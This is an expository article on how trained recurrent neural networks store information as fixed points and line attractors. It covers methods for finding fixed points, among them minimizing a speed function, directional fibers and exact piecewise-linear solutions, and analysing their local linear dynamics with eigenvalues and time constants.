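# Fixed points and line attractors in trained recurrent neural networks

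## Recurrent networks as dynamical systems

A recurrent neural network (RNN) is an artificial neural network that reads a sequence one item at a time, such as a review word by word, and carries a set of numbers forward from each item to the next as its only memory of earlier items. Training adjusts the network's weights until its answers are good, but doesn't show how the network arrives at them. One way to find out is to treat the trained network as a dynamical system, a set of variables and a rule for how they change over time, and look for the states at which it stops changing. In the best-known result on language, networks that judge whether a review is favourable keep a running score as a position along a line of nearly stationary states.

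### The update rule and four architectures

The numbers that the network carries form a vector, the hidden state $h$, with one entry for each of the network's units. At step $t$ the network combines the last hidden state with the current input $x_t$, which for text is a vector that stands for a word:

$$h_t = F(h_{t-1}, x_t)$$

The update rule $F$ is the same at every step. To get a prediction, the network applies a linear readout, which is a weighted sum of the entries of $h_t$ plus a constant. A sentiment classifier needs only one such sum, and it predicts a favourable review if the sum is above zero and an unfavourable one if it is below. The prediction therefore depends only on how far the state lies along one direction, and moving the state at right angles to that direction does not change the prediction at that step.

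Architectures differ in what $F$ looks like. The vanilla RNN has a single nonlinear layer:

$$h_t = f(W^{hh} h_{t-1} + W^{hx} x_t + b^h)$$

Here the $W$s are weight matrices, $b^h$ is a vector of constants, and $f$ is a simple function applied to each entry, usually tanh, which squashes any number to between −1 and 1. Each step overwrites the whole state, so the network can remember only information that is preserved after repeatedly multiplying by $W^{hh}$ and applying $f$.

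Gated architectures add learned gates, numbers between 0 and 1 that set how much of the old state the network keeps. The update-gate RNN (UGRNN) has one gate per unit, which blends the unit's old value with a freshly computed candidate. The gated recurrent unit (GRU), which Cho, van Merriënboer and colleagues (2014), in *Learning Phrase Representations using RNN Encoder–Decoder for Statistical Machine Translation*, introduced for translating English into French, has a second gate that can hide parts of the old state from the candidate. The long short-term memory network (LSTM) keeps a separate memory cell beside its output, with gates for how much of the cell to retain, how much new material to add and how much to pass on. Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks*, treat the LSTM's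 cell and output, stacked into one vector, as its hidden state, and they write the GRU as follows (with two constants merged here):

$$r = \sigma(W^{rh} h_{t-1} + W^{rx} x_t + b^r)$$
$$g = \sigma(W^{gh} h_{t-1} + W^{gx} x_t + b^g)$$
$$c = f(W^{ch}(r \odot h_{t-1}) + W^{cx} x_t + b^c)$$
$$h_t = g \odot h_{t-1} + (1-g) \odot c$$

The function $\sigma$ maps each entry into the range from 0 to 1, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Without the reset gate $r$, the equations describe a UGRNN. The last line matters most for memory. If a unit's candidate $c$ stays at zero, a gate $g$ of 0.99 preserves 37% of the unit's value after 100 steps, while a gate of 0.5 leaves less than a thousandth after ten. A GRU thus has a built-in way to retain information, while a vanilla RNN has to achieve this through its recurrent weights. Cho and colleagues got no meaningful result from ungated tanh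 units in their preliminary experiments.

### States, trajectories and fixed points

The hidden state of a recurrent network with two units is a pair of numbers, which can be drawn as a point on a plane. The plane is the state space, the set of all states the network could be in. As the network processes a sequence, the point jumps from place to place, and the path it follows is called a trajectory. A network with 200 units has a 200-dimensional state space, which can't be drawn, but the same terms apply.

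Now hold the input constant at some value $x^*$. From every dot on the sheet one can draw an arrow to the place where the update rule sends it. A fixed point is a state where the arrow has no length:

$$h^* = F(h^*, x^*)$$

For text, researchers usually set the input to zero, as if the network kept running with no word to read. A different input changes how the network updates its state, and so changes the fixed points. *Riding the Fixed-Point Curve* (2026) found that in the Continuous Thought Machine, a recurrent image classifier, the input to the recurrence changes at every step, so the fixed point moves and the state trails it by about one step. An untrained copy of the model was also drawn towards its fixed points, so attraction alone doesn't prove that a network has learned anything.

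Fixed points differ in how nearby states move. Khona and Fiete (2022), in *Attractor and integrator networks in the brain*, define an attractor as the smallest set of states to which all nearby states eventually flow. The simplest attractor is a single stable fixed point, which nearby states approach like a marble settling at the bottom of a bowl. A repeller is a fixed point that nearby states move away from in every direction. A saddle attracts states along some directions and repels them along others.

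Sussillo and Barak (2013), in *Opening the Black Box*, offer an example that fits on paper. It runs in continuous time, so the equations give the velocity of the state and a fixed point is a place where the velocity is zero. With $u$ for the horizontal and $v$ for the vertical coordinate, they are:

$$\dot u = (1-u^2)\,v, \qquad \dot v = u/2 - v$$

The system has three fixed points: attractors at (1, ½) and (−1, −½), and a saddle between them at (0, 0). A state that starts at (0.1, −0.1) first approaches the saddle and then moves to the attractor on the right. One that starts slightly lower, at (0.1, −0.2), ends up at the attractor on the left. The saddle lies on the boundary between starting states that lead to different attractors, so it is worth studying in a trained network even though the state never comes to rest there.

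An attractor can also be a closed loop, called a limit cycle. The state moves around the loop repeatedly, and nearby states converge to it. Trained networks use all these objects. Maheswaranathan and colleagues trained networks to remember three independent bits, each +1 or −1, and found eight stable fixed points, one for each combination, arranged roughly like the corners of a cube with saddles in between. When they trained networks to produce a sine wave at a specified frequency, the state moved in a circle, and the circles for different frequencies were stacked along a third dimension.

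### Storing a quantity and storing a choice

The object that matters most for this subject is the line attractor, and the easiest way into it is a network whose hidden state is a single number:

$$h_t = h_{t-1} + x_t$$

This network is an integrator, which means it adds up its inputs. If $h$ starts at 0, inputs of +1, +1 and −1 bring it to 1, where it stays for as long as the input is zero. With zero input, every value of $h$ is a fixed point, so the fixed points form a line.

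A line attractor is a line of fixed points to which nearby states return. Suppose a network's state consists of two numbers, one that keeps its value unless an input changes it and one that halves at every step. If we plot the first number horizontally and the second vertically, the state moves close to the horizontal axis within a few steps, wherever it starts, and keeps its horizontal position. It then stays there until an input moves it along the axis. A marble in a level gutter behaves similarly, rolling down the sides but resting anywhere along the bottom.

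A line attractor requires precise tuning. If the network multiplies its old state by 0.9 before adding each new input, only 12% of an early input remains after 20 steps. With a factor of 1.05, the same input grows to more than two and a half times its original size. Noise also degrades the stored value. Khona and Fiete explain that a line attractor corrects disturbances across the line, but disturbances along it accumulate, so the variance of the stored value grows in proportion to time.

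Compare a vanilla RNN with one unit, a recurrent weight of 2 and no constant term:

$$h_t = \tanh(2h_{t-1} + x_t)$$

With zero input, the network has two isolated attractors, near +0.96 and −0.96, and an unstable fixed point at 0. If it starts at 0 and receives an input of +1 followed by zeros, it climbs to +0.96. Another +1 then pushes it a little higher, and a −1 pulls it down to about 0.72, but it returns to +0.96 each time. The integrator would have added each of these inputs to its stored value, whereas this network retains only which side it is on. Moving it to the other side takes a much stronger input, such as −3.

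Trained networks can form both kinds of memory, depending on the task. In one task from *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, a network receives a pulse, waits between 5 and 20 steps, receives a second pulse and must report which was stronger. The network must remember a quantity, the strength of the first pulse, and it forms fixed points that retain it. *Neural dynamics outside task-coding dimensions drive decision trajectories through transient amplification* models left-or-right decisions with a trained network that settles into one of two attractors, one for each side, if the signal to act never comes.

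A network can also combine a line attractor with discrete attractors. Khona and Fiete describe networks in which the state moves along a line while evidence is still coming in, until the line gives way to two separate attractors. The effect of a small amount of evidence can be reversed at first, but past a certain point it cannot, and later evidence has little effect. This would be a poor design for classifying the sentiment of reviews, since a review can open with praise and become critical halfway through.

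A nonlinear network can behave almost like an integrator. With a recurrent weight of 1 instead of 2, the last example has only one fixed point, at 0, but a state that starts at 0.1 is still at about 0.077 after 100 steps without input. Such a state is a slow point, meaning that it changes so little per step that it is effectively fixed on the time scale of the task.

### From eye movements to trained networks

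Line attractors entered neuroscience through the question of how the brain holds the eyes still. The brain moves the eyes to one side by sending the eye muscles a brief burst of activity, but the muscles need steady tension to keep the eyes there. Some circuit must turn the pulse into a lasting step, as the one-number integrator does. A single neuron can't do this alone, because its own memory typically lasts 10 to 100 milliseconds. Seung (1996), in *How the brain keeps the eyes still*, reinterpreted existing recordings from the brainstem and cerebellum as evidence that the circuit's persistent patterns of activity form an attractive line of fixed points in its state space. Each point on the line holds the eye at a different angle.

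The mechanism is positive feedback. Each neuron's activity decays on its own, but if the neurons excite one another by exactly the amount that decays, the activity can stay constant at any level. This requires precise tuning, which *How the brain keeps the eyes still* proposed is learned. Later evidence reviewed by Khona and Fiete fits this account well. When experimenters used drugs to weaken the connections between the neurons, the integrator became leaky. They could also retrain the feedback in either direction by putting animals in an artificial visual surround that made the eyes seem to slip.

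For years, theorists built networks with such a memory by hand. *Stability of the Memory Eye Position in a Recurrent Network* (2000) modelled the eye circuit with more realistic neurons and achieved graded memory only through what the abstract calls "a careful design process". In *Flexible Control of Mutual Inhibition* (2005), Machens, Romo and Brody devised a network that could take in a stimulus, remember it and compare it with a second one. The designers of such networks know the mechanism beforehand, and the open question is whether the brain uses it too.

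By 2013, better training algorithms let researchers train a large, randomly connected network to do a task by specifying only the outputs they wanted. Because nobody had designed the resulting mechanism, researchers then had to work out how the network did the task. Barak, Sussillo and colleagues (2013), in *From Fixed Points to Chaos*, contrasted the precise wiring that most models of working memory assumed with less structured alternatives. Sussillo and Barak proposed a general method for explaining a trained network, which is to find its fixed points and slow points, both stable and unstable, and infer its mechanism from how it behaves near them.

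### Why single units explain little

A more obvious approach is to plot what each unit does as the network reads. Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) did this in *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*, using an LSTM and roughly the first 150 words of a favourable and an unfavourable review. The resulting lines are jagged and tangled, and they call them "inscrutable". Some units in such networks track something recognisable, but most do not. Maheswaranathan and colleagues also cite earlier work in which interpretable units mattered no more to performance than the rest.

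A network can hold a simple memory that is hard to see in the activity of individual units. Suppose $s$ is a running score, $w$ is a response that depends only on the latest word, and two units carry $w + s$ and $w - s$. If $w$ is large, both traces look like noise, but half the difference between them is exactly $s$. When the score is spread over several hundred units, it can't be seen in any single trace, even though the state as a whole may follow a very simple path.

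To see that path, researchers mostly use principal components analysis (PCA). PCA finds the direction in which the recorded states spread most, then the direction of greatest remaining spread at right angles to the first, and so on. Researchers then plot the states along the first two or three directions. The share of the total variance that falls along these directions measures how much of the spread the plot preserves.

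For the sentiment LSTM, that share was about 90%. But PCA ranks directions by how much the state varies along them, and a direction with little variation can still matter to the computation. In the three-bit memory network that Sussillo and Barak analysed, the input pulses that switch the bits act along directions that the first three components leave out.

Khona and Fiete point out that simple inputs can confine a circuit's activity to a few dimensions even if its internal dynamics do not. Low-dimensional activity therefore does not prove that there is an attractor, and neuroscientists have to disturb the circuit or remove its inputs and see whether the activity returns. With an artificial network, the researcher has $F$ in full and can search directly for the states that it leaves unchanged.

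## Finding the fixed points of a trained network

The simplest way to look for fixed points is to hold the input constant and apply the update rule repeatedly until the state settles. This finds attractors, and Sussillo and Barak point out that running the dynamics backwards finds repellers. Neither approach finds saddles, which repel states along some directions whether time runs forwards or backwards. Choosing a starting state that should converge to the saddle doesn't help much, because rounding errors grow along the unstable directions. If deviations along one such direction grow by 10% per step, an error of $10^{-16}$ reaches a size of 1 in under 400 steps.

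Saddles are common enough that a search for fixed points should include them. *Interpretation of the Intent Detection Problem as Dynamics in a Low-dimensional Space* (2024) looked for fixed points in several recurrent networks that classify short requests by what the user wants, and found a group of saddles in every one.

### Turning the search into a minimization

Sussillo and Barak's method hands the problem to an optimizer. For a network that moves in steps, the function to minimize is half the squared length of one step:

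$$q(h) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert F(h, x^*) - h \rVert^2$$

In physical terms $q$ is the kinetic energy of an object with unit mass. It can't be negative, and it is zero only at a fixed point, so the fixed points are the lowest places on the surface that $q$ forms over the state space. Training a network also means minimizing a function, but there the weights change. Here the weights stay frozen and the optimizer changes the state. The procedure has five steps:

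1. Run the trained network on typical inputs, record the hidden states it visits, and pick a random subset of them as starting states.
2. Choose the constant input $x^*$.
3. From each starting state, adjust $h$ to reduce $q$ until the optimizer can get no lower.
4. Keep the result if $q$ is below a chosen tolerance.
5. Merge results that lie very close together, because many starts end at the same point.

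The two-dimensional system with attractors at (1, ½) and (−1, −½) and a saddle at (0, 0) makes the search easy to follow, with its velocity in place of the step:

$$q(u,v) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(1-u^2)^2 v^2 + (u/2 - v)^2\right]$$

At (0.5, 0.5) the velocity is (0.375, −0.25), which gives $q \approx 0.10$. At (1, ½) both terms are zero, so $q$ is zero, as it is at the other two fixed points. The gradient of $q$ at (0.5, 0.5) is about (−0.31, 0.53). Moving the state against the gradient by 0.2 times its length leads to (0.56, 0.39), where $q$ falls to 0.043. Further steps against the gradient lead to the attractor (1, ½).

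From (0.3, 0.1), the system itself would move up and to the right, to the same attractor. Minimizing $q$ from there leads the other way, to the saddle, because $q$ rises on every side of a saddle, just as it does around an attractor or a repeller. The search can therefore find both stable and unstable fixed points, and a researcher has to determine their stability afterwards from the dynamics nearby.

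### Minima that are not fixed points

The optimizer stops where the gradient of $q$ is zero, and this can happen away from a fixed point. Write $s$ for the step $F(h, x^*) - h$ and $J$ for the recurrent Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of $F$ with respect to the hidden state. With $I$ for the identity matrix, the gradient is:

$$\nabla q = (J - I)^{\top} s$$

The gradient is zero in three cases. The first is a true fixed point, where the step $s$ is zero. In the second, every entry of $J - I$ is zero, so all nearby states take almost the same step. In the third, $s$ is not zero but $(J - I)^{\top}$ maps it to zero. Nearby states then take different steps, but the differences are at right angles to $s$, so to a first approximation none of those steps is shorter. Sussillo and Barak expect most non-zero minima in large recurrent networks to be of the third kind, because this requires much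 less than every entry of $J - I$ being zero.

A zero gradient doesn't guarantee a minimum either. In the two-dimensional example, the gradient of $q$ vanishes near (0.64, 0.23), where $q$ is about 0.013, but $q$ falls on two opposite sides of this point. Gradient descent from one side leads to the saddle at (0, 0), and from the other side to the attractor.

For a genuine minimum without a fixed point, Sussillo and Barak use a second system:

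$$\dot u = v - (u^2 + \tfrac{1}{4} + a), \qquad \dot v = u - v$$

A fixed point requires $v = u$ and $(u - \tfrac12)^2 = -a$. When $a = -0.09$, there are two fixed points, at $u = 0.2$ and $u = 0.8$. As $a$ rises to zero they move closer together and merge, and for positive $a$ the equation has no solution. But $q$ still has a minimum at $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12 + \tfrac{a}{2})$, where its value is $a^2/4$. Sussillo and Barak call this minimum a ghost of a fixed point. The velocity there is $(-\tfrac{a}{2}, -\tfrac{a}{2})$, and the matrix of derivatives maps it to zero. Trajectories from a wide area converge onto a single path past the ghost and slow down near it, so any explanation of the system has to include the ghost even though no trajectory comes to rest there.

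A state can also be slow without being a minimum of $q$. To collect such states, Sussillo and Barak stop the optimizer as soon as $q$ falls below a cutoff. They trained a 100-unit network to output the average of its last two input pulses. When they ran the optimizer as far as it could go, they found two points, with $q$ around $10^{-21}$, which they concede may be ghosts. When they stopped it at cutoffs between $10^{-19}$ and $10^{-4}$, they found a two-dimensional sheet of slow points. The network uses this sheet to hold the two pulse values, and a search that kept only the minima would have missed it.

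### Choices that change the answer

The first decision in the search is what constant input to give the network. For tasks with brief input pulses, Sussillo and Barak omit the input because they want to know what the network does between pulses. They had to include it for a network that produces a sine wave whose frequency depends on a steady input. With each of the 51 inputs held constant, they found a fixed point in the middle of the corresponding oscillation, and none of these points existed without the input.

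A network that runs with internal noise can hover around points other than the fixed points found by a noise-free search. *Paradoxical noise preference in RNNs* (2026) searched for fixed points first without noise and then with an objective that accounts for it, and measured how far the output at each fixed point shifted.

The starting states determine which part of the state space the search covers. Sussillo and Barak started from 600 states that their three-bit memory network had visited and found 26 distinct fixed points. For each of two rhythms, *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) used the average activity during the rhythm and five slightly altered copies of it as starting states. This is a reasonable way to find a fixed point close to the average, but it reveals little about the rest of the state space.

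The tolerance is easiest to judge as a distance. A state moves by $\sqrt{2q}$ in one step, so at $q = 10^{-8}$ it moves about 0.00014. At that speed it would cover 0.014 in 100 steps, which hardly matters if the states the network visits are several units apart. At $q = 10^{-4}$ it would cover 1.4, which is too far to treat the state as fixed during a task that lasts 100 steps. The ghost in the last example has $q = 0.000025$ if $a$ is 0.01, so it passes a tolerance of $10^{-4}$ but not one of $10^{-8}$.

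Published tolerances vary widely. *Interpretation of the Intent Detection Problem* accepted points below $10^{-8}$, and the rhythm-switching work used $10^{-10}$. *JEDI* (2026), a method for inferring dynamics from neural activity, used $10^{-15}$ for a memory task and $10^{-9}$ for recordings from the motor cortex. These numbers aren't strictly comparable, because some researchers drop the factor of ½ and because a given distance is relatively larger in a network whose states lie close together.

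A better rule is to keep a slow point only if its own step is much smaller than the change that the linear term of the approximation predicts for a typical deviation. *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis* (2020) uses this rule. Even then, a stricter tolerance makes the approximations more accurate but covers less of the region that the network uses. Sussillo and Barak chose values just below $10^{-10}$ when they needed 2,000 slow points to cover their sheet.

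Merging also needs a threshold, which defaults to 0.001 in mrnntorch's *elman_fp_finder*, a search tool for one family of networks. If fixed points are isolated and far apart, almost any small threshold gives the same count. But along a continuous line of slow points, the number left after merging depends mostly on the threshold and the number of starting points, so it isn't a property of the network.

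At a fixed point of an LSTM, both the memory cell and the output must stay constant. The output depends on the tanh of the cell, which flattens out for large values. For example, if a cell entry grows from 5 to 6, its tanh rises only from 0.9999 to 0.99999. A search that checked only the output could therefore wrongly classify a state as a fixed point while the cell was still steadily growing.

### What FixedPointFinder automates

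An optimizer needs the derivatives of $q$ to minimize it efficiently. Early search code used derivatives written by hand for a particular architecture, which is manageable for a vanilla RNN but tedious for a network with several gates. Estimating them numerically avoids the algebra but is too slow for all but the smallest networks.

*FixedPointFinder* (Golub and Sussillo, 2018) is an open-source toolbox that finds fixed points using automatic differentiation, the technique that also computes gradients during training. It works with LSTMs, GRUs, vanilla RNNs and custom designs. The researcher supplies the network, the starting states and the input. The toolbox runs the minimization from each starting state and returns the points it found, along with the recurrent Jacobian at each one, which the next stage of the analysis needs. As a demonstration, Golub and Sussillo trained a 16-unit LSTM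 on the three-bit memory task and recovered its eight stable fixed points and the saddles between them.

The toolbox now supports PyTorch as well as TensorFlow, according to its instructions, which the software index Ecosyste.ms reproduces on its *FixedPointFinder* page. Users can pair each starting state with a different input, and for TensorFlow's LSTM they must supply starting values for both the output and the cell. According to the same instructions, the package's automated tests stopped working after software upgrades in 2022 and 2023, though the search itself should still run. Because the user chooses the input and starting states, two people can run the tool on the same network and report different fixed points.

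### Following a curve instead

Minimization is a local method: each run slides into whichever low point lies below its start. Katz and Reggia (2016), in *Identifying Fixed Points in Recurrent Neural Networks using Directional Fibers*, describe a way to get from one fixed point to the next. Pick a direction $c$ and consider all the states from which the network moves parallel to $c$, forwards or backwards:

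$$F(h, x^*) - h = \alpha c$$

For a network with $N$ units, this gives $N$ equations in $N + 1$ unknowns: the $N$ components of the state and the number $\alpha$. The solutions normally form a curve, which Katz and Reggia call a directional fiber. A fixed point solves these equations with $\alpha = 0$ for any direction, so every fiber contains all the fixed points. The algorithm moves along the curve in small steps, correcting its position after each one, and finds a fixed point wherever $\alpha$ passes through zero.

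In the two-dimensional example, let $c$ point to the right. The system moves horizontally wherever $\dot v = 0$, so the fiber is the line $v = u/2$. On this line, $\alpha$ equals $(1 - u^2)\,u/2$, which changes sign at $u = -1$, 0 and 1. Following the line from left to right therefore passes through both attractors and the saddle.

In larger networks the curve can have separate pieces, and a walk along one piece doesn't reach the others. Katz and Reggia prove that their steps stay on the right path if the recurrent weight matrix is invertible and some further conditions hold, but the proof doesn't guarantee how many fixed points the walk will meet. Instead of using the usual tolerance, they compute how far the network could appear to move from each state because of rounding errors alone, and reject the state as a fixed point if the network moves farther than that.

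### Exact solutions in piecewise-linear networks

Some networks allow exact answers. If the only nonlinear function is the rectifier, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero, the state space divides into regions according to which units are positive. Inside a region the update rule is linear. Eisenmann, Monfared and colleagues (2023), in *Bifurcations and loss jumps in RNN training*, write it as $z_t = W_\Omega z_{t-1} + b$, with a separate matrix $W_\Omega$ for each region $\Omega$ and a vector of constants $b$. If $I - W_\Omega$ is invertible, the only candidate for a fixed point is:

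$$z^* = (I - W_\Omega)^{-1} b$$

A candidate is a true fixed point only if it lies in the region whose matrix produced it. Otherwise, it is called a virtual fixed point. For example, a single unit with the rule $z_t = 0.5z_{t-1} + \max(z_{t-1}, 0) - 1$ has two fixed points, because the equation for positive $z$ gives $z = 2$ and the equation for negative $z$ gives $z = -2$. If the final −1 is changed to +1, the positive region gives $z = -2$ and the negative region gives $z = 2$. Both solutions are then in the wrong region, so the network has no fixed point.

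Solving every region is difficult because a network with $M$ rectified units has $2^M$ of them, about a million for 20 units and $10^{30}$ for 100. Eisenmann and colleagues therefore search selectively, with an algorithm called SCYFI. As *Continuous-Time Piecewise-Linear Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) explains, SCYFI starts each new attempt from the last virtual fixed point it found, and under some conditions its running time then grows only linearly. It also finds cycles, in which the state returns to the same place after several steps. A search for zeros of $q$ would miss these. The points SCYFI finds are exact, but it relies on a limited number of random starts and can't guarantee that it has found everything. *Continuous-Time Piecewise-Linear Recurrent Neural Networks* extends the region-by-region solution to continuous-time networks, where most candidates are again virtual.

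A search can be guaranteed to find every fixed point if the recurrent weights have a simple structure. In *Inferring stochastic low-rank recurrent neural networks from neural data*, Pals, Sağtekin and colleagues (2024) study networks whose weight matrix has low rank $R$, which keeps the state in an $R$-dimensional space regardless of the number of units. If $R$ is 2, that space is a plane, and each rectified unit switches on or off along one line in it. With 100 units, the lines divide the plane into at most 5,051 pieces, and solving one small linear system for each piece gives all the fixed points.

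Another option is to use fewer nonlinear units. In *From Redundancy to Minimality*, Tamura and Tanaka (2026) study networks in which only $P$ units are rectified and the rest are linear, which limits the number of regions to $2^P$. They prove that, under mild conditions, a network with $Q$ separate fixed points needs at least $Q$ regions, because each region can hold only one. Storing three bits as eight stable points therefore takes at least three rectified units. Training such a small network directly often fails, so they train a larger one, compute its fixed points, and make units linear one at a time without merging any two regions that each contain a fixed point.

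None of these exact methods applies directly to standard LSTMs, GRUs, or vanilla RNNs with tanh units. Their activation functions are curved, so no region of the state space has exactly linear dynamics. Researchers still rely on numerical searches for these networks.

### How many fixed points a search can miss

A numerical search can't prove that it has found every slow point, even when it proves that a given point is slow. Katz and Reggia compared their fiber-walking method with an existing solver that starts from many states. On one 64-unit network, their method found 694 fixed points that the solver missed, and the solver found 476 that their method missed.

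Theory suggests that the totals can be far larger. In *The Distribution of Unstable Fixed Points in Chaotic Neural Networks*, Stubenrauch, Keup and colleagues (2024) analysed untrained networks with random weights. If the connections are strong enough, such a network is chaotic: its activity never settles, and tiny differences between two states grow. The expected number of fixed points then increases exponentially with the number of units. With no outside input and very strong connections, their formula gives a growth rate of about 0.26 per unit, so ten extra units multiply the number by about 14. In large networks all these points are unstable, so simulation would find none of them. Using a numerical search, they found about 40,000 in a single network of 100 units by starting from random states until almost no new ones turned up. They also found that, with strong constant input, there is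 a range of settings in which the network isn't chaotic but still has exponentially many fixed points.

These fixed points also lie away from the network's trajectories. The two occupy thin shells around the origin, with the fixed points on the inner one, and the overlap between the shells disappears as the network grows. Even so, the fixed points have some influence on the motion. When Stubenrauch and colleagues predicted the network's velocity from a linear approximation at the nearest fixed point, the correlation with the true velocity averaged about 0.5. The later journal version, *Fixed point geometry in chaotic neural networks* (Stubenrauch, Keup and Kurth, 2025), adds that each fixed point repels the state along only a small share of its directions, and that the fixed points and the trajectories spread mainly along the same axes.

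A search of a trained network can find far fewer fixed points than random networks would lead one to expect. In Sussillo and Barak's 1,000-unit memory network, 600 starts led to only 26 fixed points. This suggests that the search found nearly all the fixed points near the trajectories, but there could be others in more distant parts of the state space. The nearby points may be enough to explain how the network does its task, since a fixed point that doesn't affect the states the network visits can be left out. Missing a saddle between two attractors would be more serious, because the boundary between two answers would be left unexplained. A search usually can't produce a complete list, so it is more useful to test whether the points it did find predict how the network moves.

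## Linearizing around a fixed point

The locations of fixed points alone don't show how a network responds to small deviations or inputs near them. To study these responses, researchers approximate the update rule $F$ near each fixed point with a linear one. Because $F$ is smooth, doubling a small deviation from the fixed point roughly doubles its effect, and the effects of two small deviations roughly add. Unlike the full update rule, the linear rule can be solved for any number of steps at once.

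### From the update rule to two matrices

Write the state as the fixed point plus a small deviation, $h^* + \Delta h$, and the input as $x^* + \Delta x$. A first-order Taylor expansion keeps the value of $F$ at the fixed point and its first derivatives, and drops everything else:

$$h_t \approx F(h^*, x^*) + J^{\text{rec}}\,\Delta h_{t-1} + J^{\text{inp}}\,\Delta x_t$$

The entry in row $i$ and column $j$ of the recurrent Jacobian $J^{\text{rec}}$ is the change in unit $i$'s next value per unit of change in unit $j$'s present value. The input Jacobian $J^{\text{inp}}$ does the same for each entry of the input. At a fixed point $F(h^*, x^*)$ equals $h^*$, which can be subtracted from both sides. If the constant input is zero, $\Delta x_t$ is just $x_t$, and the result is:

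$$\Delta h_t = J^{\text{rec}}\,\Delta h_{t-1} + J^{\text{inp}}\,x_t$$

For the one-unit network $h_t = \tanh(2h_{t-1} + x_t)$, both Jacobians are single numbers. The recurrent Jacobian is $2(1 - h^{*2})$. At the unstable fixed point 0 it equals 2, so a small deviation doubles at every step. At the attractor near +0.96 it is about 0.17, so a small deviation shrinks to about a sixth of its size at every step. The input Jacobian is 1 at the unstable point and about 0.08 at the attractor, which is why the network hardly responds to further positive inputs once it has settled there.

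A vanilla RNN with many units follows the same pattern. Its recurrent Jacobian is $D\,W^{hh}$ and its input Jacobian is $D\,W^{hx}$, where $D$ is a diagonal matrix holding the slope of the activation function at each unit. These slopes depend on the state, so each fixed point has its own pair of Jacobians even though the weights are the same.

The linear approximation is good only if the linear term is large enough relative to the other terms. Sussillo and Barak require it to be larger than both the quadratic term of the expansion and the step the network would take from the point itself. At a true fixed point that step is zero, so any small enough deviation meets the requirement. At a slow point the step is small but not zero, so the deviation must be large enough for the linear term to exceed the step, yet small enough for it to exceed the quadratic term.

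### Modes, stability and time constants

Suppose the network is at a fixed point when an input $x$ arrives. The input first moves the state away from the fixed point by $J^{\text{inp}}x$. Each later step without input multiplies this deviation by $J^{\text{rec}}$, so after $k$ more steps it is $(J^{\text{rec}})^k J^{\text{inp}} x$. In this approximation, the effects of several inputs add, and, as Maheswaranathan and colleagues note, the effect of each input doesn't depend on the others.

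Repeated multiplication by a matrix is simple along certain directions. A right eigenvector $r$ is a direction that the matrix only stretches or shrinks, so that $J^{\text{rec}} r = \lambda r$, where the number $\lambda$ is the eigenvalue. After $k$ steps, a deviation along $r$ has changed by a factor of $\lambda^k$. A network with $N$ units normally has $N$ such directions, and any deviation is a mixture of them. To find how much of each the mixture contains, put the right eigenvectors side by side as the columns of a matrix and invert it. The rows of the inverse are the left eigenvectors $\ell$, and the dot product of $\ell_a$ with a deviation gives the amount of $r_a$ in it. The effect of the input after $k$ steps is then:

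$$(J^{\text{rec}})^k J^{\text{inp}} x = \sum_{a=1}^{N} \lambda_a^k \; r_a \,(\ell_a \cdot J^{\text{inp}} x)$$

Each term in the sum is one mode, an independent component of the dynamics. The dot product measures how much of the input enters the mode, $\lambda_a^k$ is the fraction that remains after $k$ steps, and $r_a$ is the direction of that remainder.

A mode with eigenvalue $\lambda$ decays if $|\lambda|$ is below 1 and grows if it is above 1. The fixed point is an attractor if every mode decays, a repeller if every mode grows, and a saddle if some modes decay and others grow. A complex pair of eigenvalues rotates the state in a plane. The angle of $\lambda$ is the rotation per step, and $|\lambda|$ determines whether the state spirals inward or outward.

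When $|\lambda|$ is exactly 1, the terms that the approximation drops determine whether a nearby state approaches the fixed point. In the one-unit network with a recurrent weight of 1, a state near the fixed point 0 never moves under the linear rule, but in the real network it slowly decays towards 0.

To express an eigenvalue as a length of memory, set $\lambda^t$ equal in size to the exponential decay $e^{-t/\tau}$ and solve for $\tau$. This gives the time constant, the number of steps in which the mode shrinks or grows by a factor of $e$:

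$$\tau = \left|\frac{1}{\ln|\lambda|}\right|$$

| Eigenvalue | Time constant (steps) | Share left after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.4 | practically none |
| 0.9 | 9.5 | 0.003% |
| 0.99 | about 100 | 37% |
| 0.999 | about 1,000 | 90% |

When an eigenvalue is just below 1, increasing it by less than one per cent can make the memory ten times longer. A perfect line attractor has one eigenvalue of exactly 1, for the direction along the line, and all its other eigenvalues are smaller than 1 in magnitude.

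Many networks in neuroscience run in continuous time, where the matrix gives the velocity of the deviation and a mode changes as $e^{\lambda t}$. The mode decays if the real part of $\lambda$ is negative, and a line attractor has an eigenvalue of 0 instead of 1. *Analysing Rescaling, Discretisation, and Linearisation in RNNs for Neural System Modelling* (2023) describes how simulating such a network in time steps of length $\Delta$ turns the matrix $A$ into $I + \Delta A$. An eigenvalue of −1 becomes 0.9 if $\Delta$ is 0.1. With a step of 2.5 it becomes −1.5, and the simulation diverges even though the original system is stable.

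### Why left and right eigenvectors differ

In a symmetric matrix the left and right eigenvectors point the same way. The Jacobian of a trained network is rarely symmetric, because unit A's influence on unit B needn't equal B's influence on A. Two units are enough to show the consequences:

$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.5 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

At each step, unit 1 keeps its value and adds half of unit 2's value, while unit 2 loses half of its own. The eigenvalues are 1 and 0.5. The mode with eigenvalue 1 persists. Its right eigenvector is (1, 0), so the network stores the lasting value in unit 1. Its left eigenvector is (1, 1), so that value is the sum of the input's two entries. The mode with eigenvalue 0.5 decays, and its right eigenvector is (1, −1).

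An input that sets the state to (0, 1) has no component along the storage direction, yet the state moves to (0.5, 0.5), then to (0.75, 0.25), and on towards (1, 0). The network retains the full input because unit 2 passes a half, then a quarter, then an eighth, and so on to unit 1, and these add up to 1. An input of (1, −1) has a component of 1 along the storage direction, but the state moves to (0.5, −0.5), then to (0.25, −0.25), and decays to zero because unit 2 gradually cancels what unit 1 received. The left eigenvector (1, 1) gives both results, since (1, 1)·(0, 1) = 1 and (1, 1)·(1, −1) = 0.

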